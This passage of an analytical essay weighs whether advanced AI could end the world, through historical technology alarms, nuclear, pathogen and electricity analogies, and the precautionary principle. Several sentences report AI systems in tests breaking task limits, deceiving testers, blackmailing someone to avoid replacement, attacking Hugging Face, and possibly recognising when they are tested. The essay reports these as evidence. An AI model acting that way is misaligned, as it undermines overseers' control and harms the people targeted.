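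Ord and colleagues also argue that the formula does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, they reply, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. On this view, a danger is worth calculating only if someone can explain how it would happen.

### Particle colliders

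Physicists have described three ways a particle collider might destroy the Earth. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that converts every atomic nucleus it touches into more of itself. It might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing alive. Or it might make a small black hole that consumes the planet.

The main argument for safety is that cosmic rays hit the Moon with more energy than any collider can produce and have not destroyed it. But whatever a cosmic ray creates there would fly on at great speed, while a head-on collision between two beams might create something slow enough to stay and grow. A 1999 study for Brookhaven's collider therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any strangelets they made would slow down and end up inside new stars, which would then explode more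 often than astronomers observe. The study concluded that the risk was below two in a billion per year.

Ord and colleagues counted about thirty steps in this argument. If each has a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 percent, far greater than the calculated risk. The argument did have a flaw, because it ignored observer selection. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out and corrected it when the collider had been running for five years.

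The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) used a better method to assess the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. They gave three arguments that it wouldn't produce dangerous black holes, each of which would still apply if the earlier ones failed. Several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth. If this was wrong too, a black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

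Giddings and Mangano did not put a number on the risk, but Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The paper objects that such a low estimate is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. The objection is right because nobody can be that sure they made no mistake.

Ord and colleagues thought CERN needed to do more before starting. As an illustration, they supposed society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no evidence that it was.

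CERN went ahead, and its collider has collided protons since 2009 without harming anyone. Ord and colleagues may still have been right to ask for more, because even with a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the collider would almost certainly have caused no harm.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape the laboratory and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

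In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them genes from animal viruses. The feared result was an epidemic, possibly global, but not human extinction. Researchers apparently complied, although no law required it.

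About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed guidelines, which were compulsory for the research it funded.

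The US National Institutes of Health began to relax its 1976 rules on recombinant DNA research within three years. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to start an epidemic, whatever genes were added to it. To test the original fear directly, researchers gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed few special precautions, and diabetics were injecting human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

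Some participants, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. But the biologists of 1974 lacked the evidence that later reassured them, and they got much of it while the precautions were in force. The pause delayed some research by only months. It is the best example here of what premise 1 recommends, except that scientists imposed the first controls on themselves.

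### Self-replicating nanomachines

Joy took his fear of nanotechnology largely from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of materials first. Drexler warned that tough replicators able to live on almost anything might crowd out real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust, which became known as the "grey goo" problem.

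Nobody could test the idea because nobody knew how to build such a machine. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that it could never be built, because its "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler thought Smalley had misunderstood the proposal. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas assumed the machines could be built and calculated how fast they could spread. Taking molecules apart and putting them together gives off heat, so Freitas estimated that machines working slowly enough to avoid obvious warming would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, which might give people time to respond.

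Drexler then changed the argument. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix explained that molecular manufacturing does not require machines that roam about and feed themselves. A desktop factory with its parts fixed in place could make another factory, but only if supplied with the right chemicals, power and instructions, so it could not spread on its own. A free-living replicator would be harder to design, less useful, and very unlikely to appear by accident. Someone might still build one deliberately, but Phoenix and Drexler thought people should worry more about ordinary weapons made cheaply and in huge numbers.

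No government banned the research. Nobody has built either the dangerous design or the safer one, so experience has not disproved the danger of grey goo. It became less worrying because engineers found that the safer design could provide the benefits, and because even the dangerous design turned out to be very far from being built.

### Mirror bacteria

Most of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

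In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating a whole mirror bacterium, and published their evidence in a technical report of about 300 pages. The immune system recognises many invaders by their molecular shapes and cuts up their proteins to identify them. It might do neither with mirror molecules, so the bacteria could multiply in people, animals and plants. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. A mirror bacterium could not digest most ordinary food, but the scientists thought it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol.

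The group included Kate Adamala, a biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. The group expected that building one would take at least another decade. They asked funders not to support work on mirror cells unless new evidence showed it was safe, but did not want to stop research on mirror molecules.

In February 2025, fifty years after the original Asilomar conference, participants at a meeting there repeated the appeal. Later that year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Hardly anyone argues for building the organism, so the dispute is now about which earlier steps to restrict. A mirror ribosome, for instance, would make it much easier to produce mirror proteins for medicine, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image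 enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were too remote to justify limits on work with mirror-image molecules.

Researchers can test much of the argument without building anything dangerous, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins or checking whether ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients that have no mirror-image form. Earlier experiments found that animals make few or no antibodies against some mirror proteins. But tests on single proteins cannot show how an entire mirror organism would fare in soil or in a human body, and nobody can safely test that directly.

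### Counting the alarms

| Feared technology | How people checked | What they decided | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | Calculation | Went ahead | Air did not ignite |
| Recombinant DNA | Expert judgement, then experiments | Paused, then went ahead with precautions | No known epidemic |
| Particle colliders | Calculation and astronomical evidence | Went ahead | No disaster |
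| Self-replicating nanomachines | Calculation and a safer design | No ban | Nobody has built one |
| Mirror bacteria | Experiments on parts, and expert judgement | Scientists urged one another not to build them | Nobody is known to have built one |

None of these five fears has come true, as a sceptic could point out, but nobody has run the experiment in two of the cases, and people took precautions with recombinant DNA.

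The list leaves out many other alarms, because people easily forget a feared technology that turned out to be harmless. Anyone who remembers only the famous alarms will therefore overestimate how often such fears have a sound basis. In 1946, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater atomic test might ignite the sea. In 1953, a US Navy weather officer, Elbert Pate, suggested that hydrogen bombs might set off typhoons. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, other scientists found errors in the idea, and a study of the 1954 tests detected no important effect on the weather. In 1969, a scientist warned in *Nature* that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might spread and turn the oceans into a jelly-like mass. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities.

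Forgetting can also make technology look safer than it is. Nielsen mentions asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer. Their inventors all meant to help humanity, and critics had little influence at first. None of these belongs in the table, because hardly anyone feared in advance that they would cause a global disaster. The designers of Castle Bravo had not worried about lithium-7 either. We could use a longer list of alarms to judge how reliable alarms are, but not to estimate how many dangers nobody thinks of beforehand.

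The failure rate of past alarms cannot be used to estimate the probability of an AI disaster. The cases are more useful for showing what settled the arguments. In each, somebody described a specific way the disaster would happen, so others knew what to check. Physicists could compare the energy burning nitrogen gains with the energy it loses, and biologists could see whether mice fell ill.

### Whether anyone can check the danger from AI

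Sceptics can say that AI has no comparable mechanism. "Misalignment" names what might go wrong, but nobody can write down a quantity, like the ratio of energy loss to energy gain, that would show whether a given system will turn against people. Carlsmith divided the danger into six claims but had to estimate the probability of each by judgement. A fear that no calculation or experiment could refute may last for decades even if it is false.

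*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the demand for that kind of evidence. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers at the contractor that made its booster rockets had warned against the launch, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The engineers had no large statistical trials. Estimates of risk are often rough and come from expert judgement, but we have to use them when doing nothing is itself a choice. This is a good argument against waiting for a precise probability, but the *Challenger* engineers had identified a specific way the launch could fail. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters, and earlier flights had come back with damaged seals.

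People who worry about AI can answer that they too have described mechanisms, which researchers have begun to test. In experiments, some systems have broken the limits of their task, some have deceived their testers, and some have blackmailed someone to avoid replacement. AI is more like recombinant DNA than the atomic bomb here, because the evidence comes from many small experiments rather than one decisive calculation. But the experiments use today's systems, while premise 3 is about much more powerful ones, which may also be better at telling when they are being tested.

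Nielsen has a different reason not to require a specific mechanism of harm. He expects very capable AI to discover destructive technologies that nobody has imagined, as Bravo's designers discovered by accident what lithium-7 could do. If he is right, nobody could describe the danger in advance. But almost any research might uncover something unexpected, so his argument applies to AI in particular only to the extent that AI speeds up discovery.

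Without a decisive check, it is hard to justify a confident prediction of doom, but nobody can offer the kind of reassurance that Konopinski and his colleagues gave about nitrogen either. The formula from Ord and colleagues makes little difference to someone who already puts the risk at 10 percent. It matters much more when a developer claims that a particular system is almost certainly harmless because, for example, it has no access to the outside world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated, at least from one another.

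## Nuclear weapons, pathogens and electricity as comparisons for AI

Because nobody can yet calculate the danger from AI, people often compare it with things they know better. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others expect AI to change the world without threatening it, and compare it with electricity.

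Each prediction drawn from such a comparison needs its own test. For example, nuclear weapons might be a good guide to whether treaties can restrain AI but a poor guide to whether AI will kill anyone.

### What scholars take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examined how scholars use the nuclear comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, followed up their references, and selected 43 works that are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded works that discussed the comparison without looking closely at nuclear history or theory, and works that made no recommendations. The sample is therefore largely work by people who already thought nuclear history was worth using. It shows how they use the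 comparison, but not how many experts have considered and rejected it.

The works deal with four problems: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and treaties, and safety rules within a country. On the early years, the philosopher Toby Ord studied the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies got important ideas out of Los Alamos despite its security. Ord concluded that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. On rivalry, Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent. They found that spending more on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

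Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI to nuclear technology provides concepts and warnings and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, even if the two aren't much alike.

Her main example of a borrowed concept is mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it to AI as "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The shared vocabulary also makes it easy to see that the cases differ, because satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, while rivals would have to guess how close a secret AI project was to success.

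Most of the warnings come from failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, so Boudreaux and colleagues advise against AI agreements that lock in one country's advantage. The same history has encouraged other scholars to propose similarly ambitious agreements for AI, because governments once took such ideas seriously. But because the plan failed, it isn't evidence that such agreements can work.

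Hatz adds that even a mismatch can be informative, since it is worth knowing if a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is true, but by this reasoning the comparison is useful whatever the result. The comparison can raise the question of whether a nuclear policy would work for AI, but answering it requires studying AI.

None of the three uses supports premise 3, that much more powerful AI could well end the world, and Hatz doesn't claim that they do. They also provide little evidence for predicting how states will behave, because there has been only one nuclear age.

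### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argue that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. They grant one similarity that matters for control, which is that both depend on inputs few countries have. Building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and training a leading AI model requires a large number of advanced chips. They estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

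They see three main obstacles to applying nuclear policy to AI. A finished model is a digital file, so once a developer releases it openly, almost nothing can stop it from spreading. Private companies lead the field, having built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built two. Peaceful AI also can't be separated from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

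The line between civil and military nuclear technology is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest when they contrast it with AI. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and India made its first nuclear explosive, in 1974, with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The real advantage of nuclear inspectors is that they can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, whereas no instrument gives a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

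In *Today's AI Threat* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation object to comparing AI with the sudden devastation of a nuclear attack. They prefer the comparison with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and harvests would fail around the world. They think AI is more likely to disrupt societies through complicated chains of effects, some of which have already begun with disinformation and political polarisation. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking produced some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race.

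This usefully corrects the picture of a single explosion, or of a box with one lid. But a slower disaster can still be larger, since famine after a large nuclear war could kill far more people than the bombs. The new comparison also doesn't show that the chain of effects would reach that scale. Climate scientists can model how smoke would cool the Earth, but nobody has a similar model of how distrust would lead to the collapse of civilisation.

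In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, compare AI to nuclear weapons. Their paper covers only military AI. They admit that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly, but they prefer clarity to precision. They chose the nuclear comparison for three reasons: nuclear arms control dealt with risks of comparable size, it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits they could verify, and AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence.

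The record of verification is a good reason for the comparison, because Fujimoto and Benz want to know how enemies can check on each other. But that record includes failures. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, noted that several nuclear treaties had collapsed in recent years. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The shared intuitions are a reason to expect readers to follow the argument, but they don't show that it is right. The claim about comparable risks assumes what a critic of the Pandora's box argument disputes.

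### Four technologies side by side

The table compares the features that matter most in these arguments.

| | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism of harm | Yes: blast, heat and radiation | Yes: infection | Yes, but only local: shocks and fires | Yes for some misuse and accidents; disputed for extinction |
| Scarce physical inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few | Few | Advanced chips, above all for training |
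| Ease of copying | Hard: each bomb needs new material | Easy: they multiply in their hosts | Knowledge is public, but each power station costs money | Very easy once a model is finished |
| Civilian value | High for reactors, almost none for bombs | High for research, almost none for an outbreak | Very high | Very high |
| Ability to act by itself | None | Spreads and evolves, but does not plan | None | Growing: agents carry out long tasks alone |
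| Ease of detection | Fairly easy | Hard in a small laboratory | Easy | Fairly easy for large data centres, hard for copied models |

For premise 3, the most important row is the mechanism of harm. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could work out roughly what it would do, and could check whether it would ignite the atmosphere. The bombing of Hiroshima then showed what such a weapon does to a city. Klyman and Piliero list several ways AI differs from nuclear weapons, including that it has not yet caused mass deaths. Anyone who infers from the bomb that AI could destroy humanity is therefore assuming that AI has a comparable mechanism of harm, which it is not known to have.

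AI can act by itself, which makes it more worrying than the nuclear comparison suggests. A bomb stays where soldiers put it, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Pathogens are closer to AI because they spread on their own, but they don't look for weaknesses in a plan to stop them. Electricity is the least similar of the three, so anyone who uses it to argue that AI is safe has to explain why such a large difference doesn't matter.

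Copying and detection mainly affect premise 4, that control would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost. Fujimoto and Benz describe how nuclear inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors measured the neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart. AI inspectors have no comparable physical signal to measure. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to convince experts in general, let alone a hostile government.

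The more civilian value a technology has, the more people would give up if governments restricted it. Hardly anyone lost anything when governments agreed to keep the smallpox virus in only two laboratories. A similar rule would be absurd for electricity, and for AI it would deprive people of a great deal.

AI resembles nuclear weapons in needing scarce inputs, pathogens in multiplying easily, and electricity in being useful. People can argue for strict controls by emphasising the inputs, or for no controls by emphasising the usefulness.

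### Manheim on pathogens

David Manheim had defended analogies against Barnett, but he thinks comparing AI risk to biorisk does more harm than good. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, he compares the two dangers by what they can attack, how well people can limit the damage, and what standards exist.

Pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly, have evolved defences and have been studied extensively. AI could attack computers, economies, courts and governments as well as bodies, and few of these evolved or were designed to withstand such attacks. People also know much more about containing pathogens, and have vaccines, laboratory rules, a treaty against biological weapons and agencies that collect reports of disease. When Manheim wrote, AI had almost nothing comparable, and it wasn't clear which incidents developers ought to report.

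One reader objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Another doubted that immunologists would call their subject well understood, since they often need trials to tell whether a new vaccine will cause a harmful immune reaction. Manheim answered that biologists at least agree on how to find out, even if the trials are expensive, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without putting it to use. This is his best point, and the mouse experiments that eased fears about recombinant DNA support it.

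His points about damage control and standards are weaker. They describe what governments have done about each danger so far, rather than the dangers themselves. Laboratories once had no safety rules either. If pathogens have reporting standards and AI doesn't, a supporter of the comparison could treat that as a reason to copy the standards.

A commenter called Steve objected that differences between two things can't be "compelling" in general. He argued that a difference matters only if it undermines the particular point someone is making. As an example, he wrote that he and Manheim are very similar in anatomy but probably quite different in their taste in films, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are alike overall.

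Manheim replied that careful people may reason like that, but most people he had heard make the comparison do not. He was happy to say that AI, like COVID-19, can grow exponentially, so acting early is important, but he strongly opposed the general claim that AI "needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". Another reader defended simple comparisons as the fastest way to introduce the subject to a complete beginner, but Manheim thought public explanations were exactly where such comparisons misled people.

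Steve is right about the logic, but Manheim's advice is about how people behave. They disagree less than the post's title suggests. Steve himself thought it would be better to call the analogy "often" unhelpful.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they call all three "normal". They mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that its economic effects will take decades to unfold, not that it is unimportant.

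They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process by which people learn to use those products. Electricity shows how long that process can take. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors and generators hardly affected productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrical machinery until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

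Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor had noticed the sepsis. Hospitals that have had a tool fail like this will be careful with the next one.

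In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but one study had already found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The group was also more interested in AI companies, governments and armies than in hospitals and factories. It expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, inside companies that face little regulation and are very good at using their own products.

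Bartha's tests help show the limits of the comparison with electricity. Electricity spread slowly because its benefits depended on reorganising factories. Companies that want to benefit from AI also have to reorganise, so AI could well spread slowly among them for the same reason. But a criminal who wants to use AI for an attack doesn't have to reorganise anything. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their case against alarm about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and the slow spread of electricity is not evidence about that.

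Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When computer worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Society responded with better software, rewards for people who reported flaws, and automatic tools that find weaknesses much faster than people can. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders gained more, partly because they had better access to their own systems. For biology, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

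Resilience is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to predict the attack. However, it worked against computer worms because society survived them and could learn from them. The AI Futures Project agrees that ordinary controls are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people. It doubts that they would work against a much cleverer AI, just as a good password protects a person from ordinary criminals but not from a determined foreign intelligence service.

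### Which history applies

Much of this dispute is about which reference class AI belongs to. If it belongs with electricity, computers and the internet, the precedents are slow change and no extinctions. The AI Futures Project thinks of AI as a self-reinforcing process, more like an epidemic than a new kind of motor. It cites the economist Tyler Cowen's description of two camps in early March 2020. "Growthers" saw COVID-19 cases rising and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" expected things to stay roughly normal because they usually do.

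COVID-19 is a convenient example because everyone knows that the growthers were right. The group anticipated this objection and mentioned the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. It replied that it was only asking people not to treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety. That is a reasonable request, though uncertainty doesn't prove danger either.

In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor say that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk and that estimates of it are merely personal judgements. They don't claim that the history of electricity reveals the chance of a catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. Their example of a speculative risk is an asteroid that in early 2025 astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements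 settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not settle much.

The AI Futures Project replied that forecasts of nuclear war are personal judgements too. A quarter of forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Governments prepare for nuclear war despite this disagreement. If AI risk has no reference class, then electricity isn't one either, and calling AI "normal" is a forecast about the economy that doesn't settle premise 3.

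Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI's worst risks with those of nuclear technology, its effect on work with that of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread with that of personal computers and the internet. He also suggests observations that would show AI departing from the pattern of earlier technologies, such as systems that substantially improve their own training without human oversight.

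### The evidence from 2026

Economic data mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and accepted their view of the labour market. According to their summary of his evidence, American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Programming, where AI has advanced fastest, shows a similar delay. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

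Thompson was much more worried about AI's help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the economic figures are no reason for him to worry less about either. They are also compatible with the AI Futures Project's forecast, in which the important changes begin inside AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so this falls short of Makrehchi's sign of a break with the past. But the change was much faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest.

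Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests, but the result makes the prediction look doubtful.

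The attack on Hugging Face also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI come mainly from putting it to use, so that the speed at which developers improve it is not directly relevant. The attack happened during a test, as did the break-ins by Anthropic's models, and slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against accidents of this kind. But the damage was limited and people recovered from it, as supporters of resilience would expect.

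### Controlling AI like enriched uranium

The argument for controlling AI like enriched uranium could hold even if AI differs from nuclear weapons in other ways. Bombs need enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make, so inspectors can limit the number of bombs by keeping track of it. If chips play the same role in AI, governments could limit dangerous AI by keeping track of chips.

Much of this also applies to AI. Developers train the most powerful models on enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make and which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips because governments can't count ideas or data in the same way. Baker, whose work she also reviews, concludes that verifying AI treaties could be about as manageable as nuclear verification has been, if inspectors concentrated on hardware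 and developed their methods in time.

Chips are an imperfect parallel to uranium. They are not radioactive, so they are easier to hide. Uranium for a bomb usually has to be about 90 percent enriched, far above the level in most power stations, but the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. The amount of uranium a bomb needs also depends on physics, which doesn't change, while better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. If a model needed 100,000 chips today and the requirement halved every year, about 100 chips would be enough after ten years, and inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss them.

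The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once a model has been trained, because copying the model takes no more training, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so ten bombs need about 250 kilograms. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. Whoever steals or downloads it still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Sastry and colleagues recognise that nuclear technology has no direct counterpart to this danger.

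This also explains why writers disagree about whether AI has a physical bottleneck. Klyman and Piliero say it does, because few organisations can train a leading model. Kapoor and Narayanan say it has nothing equivalent to enriched uranium, because others can match the leaders within months and often release their models for anyone to download. Chips limit who gets a new ability first, but they only briefly stop others from getting it too.

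A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their software or strengthen the screening of DNA orders. The original claim still holds for the period before a model exists, when governments can track the chips for the largest training runs and so notice or delay a project. But the history of enriched uranium offers no method for recovering a model once someone has released or stolen it.

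## From danger to regulation

Even if advanced AI could well end the world, a law regulating it might not reduce that danger, and might increase it. Showing that a patient is dangerously ill doesn't show that a particular operation will help. Premise 4 of the box argument, that control would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost, therefore needs separate support. It may be true of some measures, such as a reporting rule, but not of others, such as a worldwide ban.

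### Better safe than sorry

People who want governments to act before anyone has proved harm often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. At least fourteen international documents contain some version of it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) arranges these versions on a scale from weak to strong.

The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is uncertain. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, goes further. It covers any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.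 Under the strongest versions, nobody may go ahead until scientists have shown that the damage will not occur.

Sunstein considers the weak version a useful truism. People install smoke alarms without expecting a fire, so a critic who opposes every AI law until someone proves that AI is dangerous demands more certainty than people require for other precautions. But the weak version can't establish premise 4, because it supports only cost-effective measures and doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective.

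He objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. A nuclear reactor, one of his examples, might melt down, so the principle forbids building it. Without the reactor, a country may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the planet, so the principle forbids that too. The same problem arises with AI. Releasing a powerful system might lead to disaster, but banning it might leave people to die of diseases it would have helped to cure.

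Sunstein thinks the strong version seems to give guidance only because people consider some risks and ignore others. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and focus on how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. The story of Pandora encourages all three habits. It makes the harm from opening the jar easy to picture, but includes no one who suffers because the jar stays closed.

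Other lawyers defend the strong version. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that it gives companies a clear reason to research the risks of their own products. It does give guidance if it is understood as a rule about who must supply the evidence, and AI developers know far more about their systems than any government does. But somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and if no developer could supply that much, the rule amounts to a ban.

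Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI now while building the expertise to regulate it well if the need becomes clear. This approach works if the evidence arrives in time, but if the box is lethal, conclusive evidence would come too late.

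### When nobody knows the odds

Sunstein later proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. It applies when regulators can describe a catastrophic outcome but cannot assign it a probability (Knightian uncertainty). They may then do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If nobody knows what is in a box, opening it could at worst kill everyone, while leaving it shut could at worst deprive people of its benefits, so regulators following maximin would leave it shut.

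Sunstein notes that AI may be a case of this kind, but he warns in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that maximin can go wrong when removing the worst case would be very costly, would sacrifice great benefits, or would create uncertain risks of its own. The last problem matters most for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. If enforcing the ban might lead to war or permanent tyranny, its worst outcome is also a catastrophe, and maximin no longer clearly favours it. Compulsory safety testing is much easier to defend because its worst likely outcome is some wasted money and delay.

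### Pascal's mugging

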